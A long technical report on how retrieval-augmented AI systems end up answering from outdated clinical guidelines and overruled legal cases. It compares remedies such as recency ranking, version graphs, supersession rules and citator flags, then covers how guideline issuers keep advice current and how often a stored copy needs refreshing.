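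This comparison detects only changes the issuer has already published. It would have missed the EAU's outdated listing of sacituzumab govitecan, which remained for ten months after the failed trial. To find such cases, specialists must search for new evidence. That took the Spanish team about ten hours per recommendation, so a hospital could do this for only a small part of the sample.

*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating AI systems, can automate part of the routine work by checking whether the retrieved documents were current on the date of a decision. The check uses a versioned snapshot of the corpus rather than a language model, and it returns "unknown" when it cannot determine the answer. A hospital should report those unknowns separately, because counting them as current would hide the documents whose status nobody has recorded.

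## Marking which documents still apply

A program can check whether a document is current only if someone has recorded its status or the program can infer it from other documents in the corpus. Engineers have tried several ways to pass that information to the search system or the model. Lawyers have relied on marks showing whether a document still applies since the nineteenth century.

### Why similarity search cannot tell old from new

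Two versions of a rule that differ in one number get nearly the same vector, as in Yadav's example of the two ports. If a company changes its refund period from 30 days to 60, a customer who asks how long the period lasts mentions neither number. So both versions match the question about equally well, and small differences in wording determine which one ranks first.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search by meaning ranks an outdated value first. The test used 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rides for, and kept 468 of them for the final results. The search put an outdated value first for 53% of these and the current value first for 46%.

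Similarity is no better for detecting the change when the new statement arrives. In Yadav's comparison of statement pairs, even with the best threshold, a third of the statements classed as repetitions were misclassified.

### Preferring recent documents

The simplest remedy is to let the date decide. Murshed took the two closest matches for each question and put the later one first, which raised the share of questions with the current value on top from 46.4% to 92.5%. But a language model still has to answer from the results. Murshed gave two models the top five results for each question, once without dates and once with the year of each statement:

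| Search results | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of similarity | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Later of the top two first | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Replaced versions removed | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the re-ordering that nearly doubled the search's accuracy made Qwen's answers worse by 22.9 percentage points. The old value was still in the list, and Qwen apparently favoured whatever came later. When Murshed reversed the list, the loss became a gain of 13.9 points. Ouyang and colleagues saw the same preference in a smaller Qwen model. A developer who measured only the top search result would have missed the drop in answer quality.

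Showing the dates almost removed the difference and takes almost no effort. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone helped very little, but they gave their models a single old document, with nothing to show whether a newer one had replaced it. Murshed's models usually received both versions and only had to pick the later one. The latest value was also always the right one in Murshed's test, which a hospital can't assume.

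Recency ranking can also bury old advice that still holds. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes a score in which similarity counts for 35%, time for 25%, trust in the source for 25% and links to other passages for 15%. While a passage is valid, its time score is

time score = 2^(−age in days ÷ 30)

and once its validity interval has ended, the score is fixed at 0.05. On an artificial set of changing company policies, the method put the right passage first 62% of the time, compared with 31% for similarity alone. But the formula falls below 0.05 after 130 days. With these default settings, a recommendation that has been in force for six months gets a lower time score than one that has expired. Xu advises adjusting the weights to the subject, and a half-life of several years would suit guidelines better. It would then be too slow for advice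 on new drugs.

When Yadav sorted a larger pool of results by date, the model attempted only 72 of 130 questions about software settings. The most recent statements were probably about other settings and had displaced the relevant ones.

### Linking versions in a graph

A system can record in advance which documents are versions of one another, instead of comparing dates at search time. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) does this for software manuals. A language model reads the first pages of each file to find its title and version number. The program then groups the versions of each manual, links them in order, and stores the differences between consecutive versions as separate entries. A model classifies each question by whether it concerns the contents of one version, the list of versions or a change between versions. If the question names a version, the system searches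 only that version's text.

The test had 100 questions about 34 files. With the largest of three language models, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly and ordinary RAG 58%. The two systems scored almost the same on the 40 questions that did not depend on the version. On the other 60, the published figures work out to 90% for VersionRAG and about 38% for ordinary RAG. The ten hardest questions asked when something had changed, although no list of changes mentioned it. VersionRAG answered six of them and ordinary RAG none. With the smallest language model, VersionRAG scored only 55% overall, against 47% for ordinary RAG, partly because that model misjudged more of the questions.

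Software manuals suit this method because they have regular version numbers. Huwiler and colleagues warn that the method may fail on documents identified by date, as the EAU's editions are, or on files that give the version only in the file name. Their test questions also tend to name a version, whereas a doctor asks what applies now. To answer that, the system would have to assume that the latest version is in force, which is wrong when an issuer has withdrawn a guideline without replacing it.

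### A rule that retires replaced facts

MemStrata, which Yadav's company makes, works on single statements. It splits each one into a subject, a relation and a value, and gives it a validity interval. No similarity score or language model decides what replaces what. Suppose a hospital loads three lines in this order:

1. March 2024: Isolation on Ward 4 lasts 10 days.
2. March 2024: Visiting on Ward 4 ends at 8 pm.
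3. June 2025: Isolation on Ward 4 lasts 5 days.

The second line has a new relation, so the program simply stores it. The third has the same subject and relation as the first but a different value, so the program ends the first line's interval and begins a new one:

| Subject and relation | Value | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 4, length of isolation | 10 days | March 2024 | June 2025 |
| Ward 4, end of visiting | 8 pm | March 2024 | |
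| Ward 4, length of isolation | 5 days | June 2025 | |

A search for current rules covers only the rows without an end date. The 10-day rule stays in the table for anyone who needs to know what applied in 2024.

In Yadav's June 2026 tests, MemStrata correctly answered 95% to 100% of questions about changed software facts, compared with 20% to 47% for two versions of ordinary RAG. When the models had to answer, ordinary RAG gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time and MemStrata at most 3%. Switching the rule off cut MemStrata's average from 99% to 33%, so the improvement clearly came from the rule. But each of the four test sets had only 20 to 30 pairs of statements, written from templates in which one value changed, which is exactly the kind of change the rule detects.

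Suppose someone loads the 2024 file again in July 2025. The program receives "10 days" after "5 days", so it treats this as a change and restores the old rule. In Yadav's October 2026 study, this fault made the memory system much less accurate than ordinary RAG, which still answered 53.1% of the questions correctly on the same input. A ban on restoring retired values would prevent this error, but it would also block a real decision in September to return to 10 days.

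Effective dates would settle both cases, because the reloaded file would still be dated March 2024 and the new order September 2025, no matter when they arrived. Yadav also recommends recording who made the change, since otherwise anyone could label an outdated or malicious file as a correction.

Good dates don't help when a change has no simple new value. In the same study, an automatic screening of 707 real software fixes found only 130 (18%) that consisted of replacing one value with another. Clinical guidance probably has the same difficulty. The EAU, for example, left sacituzumab govitecan out of its 2025 edition. A rule that marks a recommendation as outdated only when a new value replaces it would leave the old recommendation marked as current. Only a record that the 2025 edition replaced the whole 2024 edition would mark it as outdated.

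The program also has to recognise when two statements concern the same thing. In Murshed's test, a rule that matched full names put the current value first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9%. Matching names more loosely raised it to 71.4%, and applying the same matching to the question raised it to 83.1%. Guidelines also abbreviate drug names, so a hospital would need a list of the variants.

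Marking outdated statements correctly doesn't help if the search ignores the marks. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system already in use, on 150 facts. Graphiti gave the old statement an end date in 157 of 179 changes, but its standard search ignored those dates and put the current value first only 34.7% of the time. Ranking valid statements first raised this to 83.3%. Deleting old statements avoids this problem but creates a worse one. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a language model edits or deletes stored statements as new ones arrive. With the smaller of two models, it deleted facts that the new statements did not mention, and for 13% of the questions the results contained no version of the fact.

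### Warnings, refusals and live checks

A system can leave the old document in the results and tell the model that the document has expired. The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested nearly always used a stated end date correctly. Cruder labels also help. When Yadav removed the wording that identified the old versions in an earlier test, the accuracy of ordinary RAG fell by up to 14 percentage points.

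A warning doesn't supply the current answer, though. Yadav changed 40 small pieces of code and asked a model how they now behaved. The model got none right with only an outdated summary, 39 right with the current code, and all 40 right with the current code and a warning about the summary.

If the current text is missing, the system could refuse to answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models do this in law. Each question gave a passage from a US court opinion and five possible summaries of what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right summary with one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six text-writing models still chose a summary in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, which writes no text, did so in 30%, but it also refused 26% of the questions that had a right answer, compared with less than 8% for the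 text-writing models.

Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how often the right source is missing. If it is missing for ten questions in a hundred, then at these rates Jev would choose a wrong source for three of the ten and refuse about 24 of the other 90. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most careful of the text-writing models, would choose a wrong source for about four of the ten and refuse at most seven of the 90. Doctors would probably stop using a system that refused about a quarter of their answerable questions. Demir got a better result by accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model such as Jev agreed, and sending disagreements to a person. This halved the wrong citations.

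These models had to detect that no option fitted the passage. An outdated guideline usually does fit the question, so there is less to signal that the model should refuse. It would be safer to have a fixed rule that the system never answers from a passage whose status nobody has confirmed. But in a corpus with no recorded statuses, that rule would block every answer.

The system could instead check a document's current status before it answers. An open web search returns other pages along with the right one, and it gave mixed results in the medical tests described earlier. Looking up one named document on its issuer's website is narrower and should cause less confusion. It also removes the copy lag for that document, if the issuer publishes the status in a form a program can read.

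### How lawyers mark overruled cases

Lawyers have long had a service of this kind, called a citator, which lists the later authorities that cite each case. In the United States, a court's decision can bind later courts until a court with sufficient authority overrules it. The text of the old decision stays unchanged in the law reports, so a lawyer who read only that text could rely on a rule that no longer applies. According to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*, a salesman named Frank Shepard began publishing such lists in the 1870s. LexisNexis now runs Shepard's, Westlaw has a rival called KeyCite, and Bloomberg Law has BCite.

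Legal editors read new decisions, record how each one treats the cases it cites, and attach a symbol to the older case. Vanderbilt University's *1L Legal Research*, a guide for first-year students, explains the main symbols. Shepard's puts a red stop sign on a case that a court may have overruled or reversed, and a yellow triangle on one that later courts have criticised or limited. A red flag in Westlaw's KeyCite means the case is no longer good law on at least one point. The other points may still stand, so the guide tells students to read the later decision before rejecting a flagged case. Westlaw also has a red and white striped flag for cases that a court has overruled only in part.

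A court decision can lose its basis without any court mentioning that decision. In an example from Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw tip of the week*, Case A relies on Case B, which Case C later overrules. No court has overruled Case A itself, so it would have no ordinary flag. Westlaw's KeyCite marks such cases with a separate orange warning. A guideline that rests on a retracted trial has the same problem as Case A.

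Editors disagree and make mistakes. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) describes law librarian Paul Hellyer's study of 357 citations that at least one of the three services had marked as negative. Only 53 had a negative mark from all three. Some of the disagreement came from false alarms, and the sample leaves out the many citations that no service marked. But the sample also included four cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled. Each service mislabelled at least one of the four, and one mislabelled three.

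### When AI tools have the marks and still go wrong

The companies behind Shepard's and KeyCite also sell AI research tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on 202 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three.

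Many of these errors involved a source that did not apply because it came from the wrong court, place or statute, or had been overruled. Such sources contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from Westlaw, or roughly 6% to 8% of each tool's answers. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, including some about overturned cases, and tested the tools in spring 2024, so current users may see a different rate.

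One error shows how a document can be correctly marked as valid even though a rule it states no longer applies. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard and cited a case called *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so its positive symbol from Shepard's was correct. But the standard it described came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A grounding check that compared the answer with *Reynolds* would probably have passed the answer.

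Westlaw's tool several times stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answer first and then suppressed citations to red-flagged cases. If so, hiding the citation removed the reader's only clue that the rule had been overruled. To keep an overruled rule out of the answer, a filter has to remove the case before the model reads it.

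### Can a model do the citator's work?

If models could recognise overruled cases themselves, publishers would need fewer editors, and issuers in other fields could produce similar marks cheaply. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this with 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave five models the full text of the later decision, which explicitly overruled the earlier one, and asked three questions about each pair:

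| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name every case that this decision overruled | 73.3% | 71.2% |
| Did this decision overrule the earlier case? (always yes) | 42.4% | 75.4% |
| Did the earlier case overrule this decision? (always no) | 100% | 100% |

The other three models did much worse on the first two tasks. Gemini scored low on the second mostly because it was cautious, answering "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly answered "no" 55 times. A perfect score in the last row requires only comparing two years. GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of decisions since 1954 but for only 35% of those before 1882, though only 17 decisions were that old.

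Models still make mistakes when they are given only the relevant passages. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models only the passages that discussed the earlier case and asked them to sort 239 citations into five broad kinds of treatment. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time. It found 21 of the 30 cases that a court had invalidated and would have left the other nine unmarked. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

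Courts often have to apply the version of a statute that was in force when the events happened, and newer models still have trouble choosing the right one. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), all nine model set-ups in the main test scored above 70% on cases under the new version and below 25% on cases under the old one. Outside the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.6% on old-law cases with little reasoning and 32.9% with the most. Nearly all the models in *LexKairos* (2026) were better at ordering the events in a case file than at recalling when statutes changed, which may partly explain why they choose the wrong version. A legal research system should therefore use the date of the events to select the version before giving the text to the model.

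### Which remedies need a declaration

Several of the remedies can work with only dates or version numbers, as long as the issuer supplied them and the corpus includes the newer text. The rest require someone to decide that a rule has ended and record that decision where a program can find it.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by recency | Correct dates | Old advice that still holds |
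| Version graph | Version numbers or dates in order | Withdrawal without a replacement |
| Supersession rule | Effective dates and a new value for the same item | Advice that the issuer simply drops |
| Warning with an end date | A declared end date | The current answer may still be missing |
| Refusal when status is unknown | A confirmed status for most documents | Blocks sound answers where nobody has recorded one |
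| Live status check | A status published by the issuer | Changes the issuer has not yet made |
| Citator flag | An editor's judgement on each later decision | Editors' errors, and old rules repeated in valid documents |

Dates are enough in the most common case, where a new edition replaces an old one and both are in the corpus. They don't show whether a document was withdrawn without being replaced, or which recommendations still apply after a partial update. Lawyers pay publishers to make those judgements. In medicine, the bodies that issue the advice have to supply most of the marks showing what still applies.

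## How issuers keep clinical guidance current

Labels showing which advice still applies are no more current than the issuer's last review of the evidence. If a professional society hasn't done one for six years, its website will still list the six-year-old advice as in force. Issuers have five main ways of deciding when to do a new review, and they often combine them.

| Method | What prompts a change | What it misses |
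|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | A set number of years has passed | Evidence that arrives between reviews |
| Automatic expiry | The document lapses on a set date unless the issuer renews it | Early changes, and advice that is still sound when it lapses |
| Monitoring | A search finds a study that could change the advice | Studies outside the search |
| Ranking by need | The question matters and new evidence has appeared | Surprises in questions that rank low |
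| Living guideline | Frequent searches, with each recommendation updated separately | Anything that happens after the money or the urgency runs out |

### Review dates and expiry dates

A review date commits the issuer to a check, but the old advice stays in force if the check is late. In their guideline on functional constipation, the European and North American paediatric gastroenterology societies (2026) suggest commissioning an update within three years so that the new edition can come out within five. A trial published just after the literature search for one edition could therefore take more than five years to affect the guidance.

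NICE used to review its guidelines every three years, but a review did not always lead to a new edition. Martínez García and colleagues found that, as of May 2013, NICE had updated 21 of its 166 current guidelines. Some of the others were probably too new to need updating. In the nine updated guidelines they studied, the median gap between versions was 7.2 years, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0. That median excludes guidelines NICE had not updated, so the typical wait may have been longer.

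NICE carried most of the older advice into the new editions without reviewing the evidence again. It recorded just over half of its changes and deletions to existing recommendations, and explained about a quarter. Researchers comparing the editions had to get the originals from inside NICE because they were no longer on the website, so it would have been hard for an outsider or a program to identify what had changed. By 2014 NICE had suspended the three-year reviews and was introducing quick checks two, six and ten years after publication, with full reviews at four and eight years.

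Automatic expiry would suit AI systems well, because each document would state the end date that large models need. But the issuer would have to guess that date years ahead. A five-year limit would have cancelled at least five of the nine NICE guidelines more than two years before their replacements came out, although most of their recommendations stayed in force afterwards. The limit also would not have helped with advice that a trial overturned in the first year.

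According to *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016), AHRQ, the US agency whose old guidelines Shekelle and colleagues assessed, decides case by case whether to update a systematic review, archive it or keep watching the literature. It considers how much people use the review, whether new research exists and whether the conclusions are probably dated.

### Searching for decisive studies

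Issuers that monitor the literature update their advice when they find a study that could change it, but they spend most of their effort reading studies that don't affect it. In the Spanish assessment, only about one reference in 570 was a key reference, and the first pass through all the references took almost half of the 1,171 hours.

*Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* tested two searches that take less work on the same guidelines. The narrower search used as few terms as possible in MEDLINE alone, with filters for treatment studies and systematic reviews. The other used PLUS, a database of studies that its staff have already appraised, drawn from about 120 journals.

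| | Full search | Narrower search | PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to screen | 39,136 | 12,486 | 4,486 |
| Key references found | 69 | 62 (90%) | 18 (26%) |
| Recommendations flagged for updating | 25 | 22 (88%) | 10 (40%) |
| Hours to design and run the search | 279 | 174 | 28 |

PLUS did badly mainly because it didn't cover the journals that had published most of the key references. For prostate cancer, it found one of the 11 key references.

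The figures for the narrower search somewhat overstate its performance. The researchers could not write a narrow search for ten of the 87 clinical questions, so they used results from the full search instead. Where they did use the narrow search, it found 39 of 46 key references (85%), but only when they pooled the results for each guideline. Searches for the individual questions found only 25 of the 46, because a study that mattered for one question often turned up in the search for another. The full search also determined which references counted as key, so narrower searches could not score for finding anything it had missed.

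The narrower search would have missed three of the 25 outdated recommendations, but it would have saved about 490 of the 1,171 hours if screening time fell in proportion to the number of references. That seems a worthwhile tradeoff for routine monitoring, provided the issuer runs a full search every few years. Four of the seven references the narrower search missed were systematic reviews, which a separate search of a review database might have found.

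Few researchers have compared methods of checking whether clinical guidance is out of date. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*, a systematic review, lists eight studies, and only one of them compared two such methods.

### Cochrane's move from schedules to priorities

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, has tried three policies. According to Garner and colleagues, it first aimed to update each review when new evidence appeared, then every two years, and then according to need and priority. More than 20 years of experience had shown that keeping every review continually up to date was not feasible. By April 2020, Cochrane was telling authors that routine updates every two years were no longer necessary (Cochrane, 2020), although one editorial group's *Updating policy up to 31 March 2023* kept that schedule for active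 topics. The current handbook chapter, *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2023), recommends assessing reviews periodically instead. A review should be updated if its question still matters to decision makers and new data or methods would meaningfully affect the findings.

Many Cochrane reviews go years without an update. Bastian, Doust and colleagues, in *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, followed a group of reviews that Cochrane had updated in 2003. By the end of 2018, the median time since their last update was seven years. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, examined 8,477 reviews and found that 64.3% had never been updated. Among the rest, the median interval between updates was 57 months.

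Some of the reviews without an update were recent, and some dealt with questions that research had already settled. But Cochrane does not routinely state whether it plans another update or considers the evidence conclusive. Readers and programs often can't determine whether a ten-year-old review is finished or neglected.

A reasonable defence of Cochrane's policy is that most updates change little. The 2003 updates led to a major change in the conclusions of only 2.8% of the reviews. *Investing in updating* (2005) also found that updates took considerable time and resources and often might not change the conclusion. It suggested setting priorities instead of following a rigid timetable.

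A settled question can reopen, which is the weakness of ranking. Garner and colleagues give the example of steroids for women in preterm labour. A well-known Cochrane review appeared to show that the drugs helped the babies, and more trials seemed unnecessary. In 2015, a large trial in low- and middle-income countries found that promoting the treatment increased newborn deaths and suspected infections in mothers. An issuer that had stopped searching for new evidence could have missed the trial, so even low-ranked topics need an occasional quick search.

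Priorities can also shift for reasons unrelated to the evidence on a topic. According to a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), NICE focused its guideline work in 2020 on topics that were critical to treatment or concerned COVID-19, partly so that clinicians who would have sat on guideline committees could care for patients. Guidelines on other subjects had lower priority, however old they were.

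### The Australian stroke guidelines

One of the first living guidelines was the Australian guideline on stroke, run by a charity called the Stroke Foundation. SBS's *World-first stroke project to save lives* describes a patient whose surgeons removed a clot from his brain in March, a few months after a study had extended the time limit for this operation from six hours to 24 for some patients. The guideline did not yet include the finding, but his hospital knew about it because it had taken part in the study. The Australian government gave the foundation and Cochrane Australia A$1.5 million to get new findings into the guideline sooner.

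The programme searches every month for new trials and systematic reviews. *Feasibility of national living guideline methods* (Hill, English and colleagues, 2022) reports that the searches produced about 350 abstracts a month across 96 topics, which took 16 hours to review. Staff extract the data from relevant studies. A small group of clinicians and people with experience of stroke then proposes any change, and a steering group must approve it before publication. The first four major updates contained 34 new or revised recommendations.

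Most of the experts who worked on the guideline thought monthly searches were unnecessary. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, collected 57 assessments of individual topics from 33 of them. In 49 assessments the expert wanted continual updating, but in only three did they want monthly searches, while in 17 they favoured yearly ones. For almost two-thirds of the topics, new studies had not changed the advice. The number of new studies did not determine whether the advice changed. Five studies changed the advice on patent foramen ovale, a small hole in the heart, but five on getting patients moving early did not change the advice on that topic.

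Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, surveyed the guideline's users and developers. Of the users who answered, 69% trusted it more than earlier editions. However, only about 1% of the mailing list took part, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. Of 41 developers, 23 said living methods had increased their workload. The guideline also depends on volunteers, which Wiles and colleagues list as a threat to its future.

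Funding has also been a recurring problem. In its *Federal Election Platform 2025* (2025), the Stroke Foundation asked for A$390,000 a year and warned that without new funding it could not continue the guideline in the same way. The April 2025 edition of the *Australian and New Zealand Living Clinical Guidelines for Stroke Management* (2025) acknowledges "previous" financial assistance from the government. In the *Federal Pre-budget Submission 2026–27*, the foundation requested A$405,000 a year. According to STARDIT, a wiki that documents research projects, a partner organisation secured funding after the pilot that allowed the monthly reviews to continue.

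By the time of the second request, the programme had produced 78 new or updated recommendations since 2018, or about ten a year. At the requested budget, each would cost roughly A$40,000. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the volunteers' time and includes money for a new guideline on childhood stroke. The foundation cites an economic evaluation that found a return of $21 for every dollar invested. The figure calls for some caution because it appears in a funding request, but the savings from preventing even a few cases of severe disability would cover a budget of this size.

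Guidance outside the living programme can go out of date. For example, an Australian guideline on childhood stroke dates from 2017, the same year as the last conventional edition of the adult guideline. The foundation describes the childhood guideline as no longer current.

### NICE's COVID-19 guidelines

The methods document for NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2021) describes how NICE worked faster during the pandemic. Staff followed new studies and collected feedback from the health service. Each piece of evidence could lead to no update, a change of wording, a rapid update or withdrawal. To save time, NICE reused evidence reviews from an Australian COVID-19 group and did not analyse cost-effectiveness. Outside organisations had between one day and two weeks to comment.

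McFarlane and colleagues found that NICE published updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them. That average includes many withdrawals of advice about running services, which needed no new synthesis of evidence. For recommendations based on quantitative evidence, the average was 38 days. The German cancer guidelines took 1.7 years to adopt treatments supported by large trials, but that delay was measured from the trial's publication. NICE's 29-day average excludes the time between a study's publication and the decision to act on it.

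When the urgency passed, NICE went back to its ordinary methods. It took the guideline out of living mode in March 2024 and announced this in the same document, so readers could see that the continuous searches had ended.

Living systematic reviews have been updated less reliably. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a survey of 76 such reviews. Among those with a planned update schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None of the 76 carried a notice that it had stopped being a living review. An abandoned living review can mislead more than an ordinary old one, because the word "living" suggests that someone is still checking it. A search system that gave extra weight to living documents would make the problem worse.

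Issuers can make a programme easier to sustain by keeping only some recommendations in living mode, as McFarlane and colleagues advise. *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* (2026) describes a panel that voted on which recommendations to include. According to the paper, a recommendation can leave living mode once the evidence is more certain and new studies are unlikely to change it, which frees resources for other recommendations.

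### AI-assisted updating

The Australian stroke project began with the promise, in SBS's report, that artificial intelligence would gather the latest research. Eight years later, there is little published evidence of AI doing this in a living guideline. Ismaila, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, searched six databases up to March 2026. They screened 1,090 records and found three studies that qualified:

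- A 2009 method compared two editions of the British asthma guideline, carried unchanged parts over into a computer-readable version, and picked out the sentences that needed new work.
- A 2024 framework searches continuously for new studies and uses machine learning to rank them. Its developers are piloting it on reviews of cancer treatments.
- A 2026 framework uses AI to monitor the literature and extract data, and leaves the critical appraisal and decisions to people.

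None of these papers tested AI-assisted updating against the usual process in a working guideline programme, and none used AI to draft recommendations. However, Ismaila and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed articles that linked AI to living guidelines or closely related reviews, so they left out many general tools. Today's models are also far more capable than the systems in these papers. The lack of trials is a reason to run some, but it is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

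Screening is the obvious first task to give AI. If AI had done all the initial screening in the Spanish assessment, it would have saved about 570 hours. Roughly 600 hours would have remained, including the time specialists spent deciding which studies were strong enough to matter, which they often disagreed about. Li, Wu and colleagues are less sure that AI will speed up updates than that it will speed up new reviews, because an update means fitting new evidence into an existing analysis and reconsidering its conclusions. A committee would also still have to meet and consult. AI is therefore more likely to shorten the time an issuer takes to notice a decisive study than the time it takes to agree on a response.

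### The costs of faster updating

Delay can harm patients, as the sacituzumab govitecan case suggests. A stroke patient whose hospital kept to the old six-hour limit could also have missed an operation that can prevent disability.

But an issuer that moves quickly will sometimes change its guidance after one trial and regret it after the next. Two beta-blocker trials reported conflicting results in August 2025. A committee that rewrote its advice after either one might have had to revise it again in November, when the pooled analysis came out.

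Martínez García and colleagues point out that frequent changes also make advice harder to put into practice. The stroke guideline has changed or added a recommendation about every five weeks on average. A stroke specialist can probably keep up with that, but a family doctor who relies on dozens of guidelines could not if they all changed that often. An AI system could help by bringing up a changed recommendation when a patient it applies to comes in.

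Nobody has yet shown that living guidelines improve patients' health. McFarlane and colleagues did not study outcomes, and Wiles and colleagues measured opinions and website visits. The case for living guidelines rests on speed, users' trust and the reasonable assumption that newer advice is usually better.

An issuer can avoid much of the conflict by separating noticing new evidence from changing the advice. It could search often, with few resources, and publish a short notice within days when a trial casts doubt on a recommendation. It could withdraw advice quickly when the new evidence shows harm, but wait for a second trial before deciding whether a modest benefit is real. NICE's COVID-19 methods already allowed staff to withdraw a recommendation on safety grounds.

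### When the issuer is late

No AI system can report a decision that an issuer has not made. Between May 2024 and March 2025, even a system with everything the EAU had published could only have warned the doctor about the failed trial. It could not have reported that the next edition would drop sacituzumab govitecan and add trastuzumab deruxtecan. A good model might have predicted both changes from the trials, but the doctor would then have had a model's prediction instead of a recommendation that a committee had weighed and would answer for.

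A guideline also cannot take account of results that a company or research team has not released. Until then, the guideline, the trial literature and the model's training can all support the same wrong advice, and comparing them will not expose the error.

A system also can't determine from an unchanged recommendation whether the issuer has looked for new evidence. If a recommendation has stayed the same for eight years, the issuer may have searched last month and found nothing, or it may not have searched at all. Issuers could fix this with little effort by printing the date of their last search beside each recommendation.

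## Refreshing the copy an AI system uses

When an issuer changes its advice, the operator of the AI system, which may be a hospital or a software company, still has to get the change into the corpus. The operator controls the copy lag, though it can't make the EAU reconsider a drug sooner.

### How fresh a copy stays

Suppose an issuer changes a document at random moments, r times a year on average, and the operator downloads it again every T years. The chance that the copy still matches the source t years after a download is e^(−rt). This starts at 1 and falls to e^(−rT) just before the next download. Averaging it over the whole interval gives

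average freshness = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

| Changes a year (r) | Refresh every 3 years | Every 6 months | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 90% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 79% | 99.9% |

A rate of 0.07 roughly matches the Spanish recommendations, 81% of which were still valid after three years. A rate of 1 is somewhat faster than NICE's advice on COVID-19 drugs changed. To keep average freshness at 95%, the operator would have to refresh the slow-changing document about every 18 months and the fast-changing one about every five weeks.

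A copy is less likely to match its source at the end of a refresh interval than on average over the interval. With r = 1 and a refresh every three years, only 5% of copies still match just before the next download.

Freshness here means agreement with the issuer's current text, so it does not account for issuer lag. The Spanish figure is only a rough guide to r because it counts advice as expired even if the issuer had not yet changed it.

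Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived this formula for web crawlers, the programs that revisit web pages and store copies for search engines. They tested the assumption that pages change at random by downloading about 720,000 pages every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the expected pattern. Wolf, Squillante and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines*, found that updates to a busy website could follow quite different patterns, and they allowed for pages that change only at set times. Some guidelines also change at set times. The last two EAU editions both came out in March, so a download soon after publication is more useful than one in February.

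### Should fast-changing documents get more refreshes?

Suppose an operator can make only a limited number of refreshes. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that refreshing every document equally often then gives average freshness at least as high as refreshing each document in proportion to how often it changes, and usually higher.

Their example has two pages. One changes nine times a day, once in each ninth of the day, and the other changes once a day. Nobody knows the exact moments. Suppose the crawler can make only one refresh a day:

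- If it refreshes the slow page at midday, there is a one-in-two chance that the day's change has already happened. The copy then stays right for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a day.
- If it refreshes the fast page in the middle of one of its nine intervals, there is again a one-in-two chance that the change has happened. But the copy stays right for only 1/18 of a day, so the expected gain is 1/36 of a day.

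The same refresh is worth nine times as much on the slow page, because the fast page soon changes again.

With ten refreshes a day, the freshness formula gives these results for the two pages:

| Refreshes a day (fast page, slow page) | Fast page | Slow page | Average | Average if the fast page counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 (proportional) | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 and 5 (even) | 46% | 91% | 69% | 61% |
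| 7 and 3 | 56% | 85% | 71% | 66% |

Moving four refreshes from the fast page to the slow one lowers the fast page's freshness by 17 percentage points and raises the slow page's by 27. Cho's thesis proves that the even policy is at least as good as the proportional one for any mixture of change rates, and estimates the effect for the web at the time. With one refresh a month on average, 12% of copies would be fresh under the proportional policy, 57% under the even one and 62% under the best possible one.

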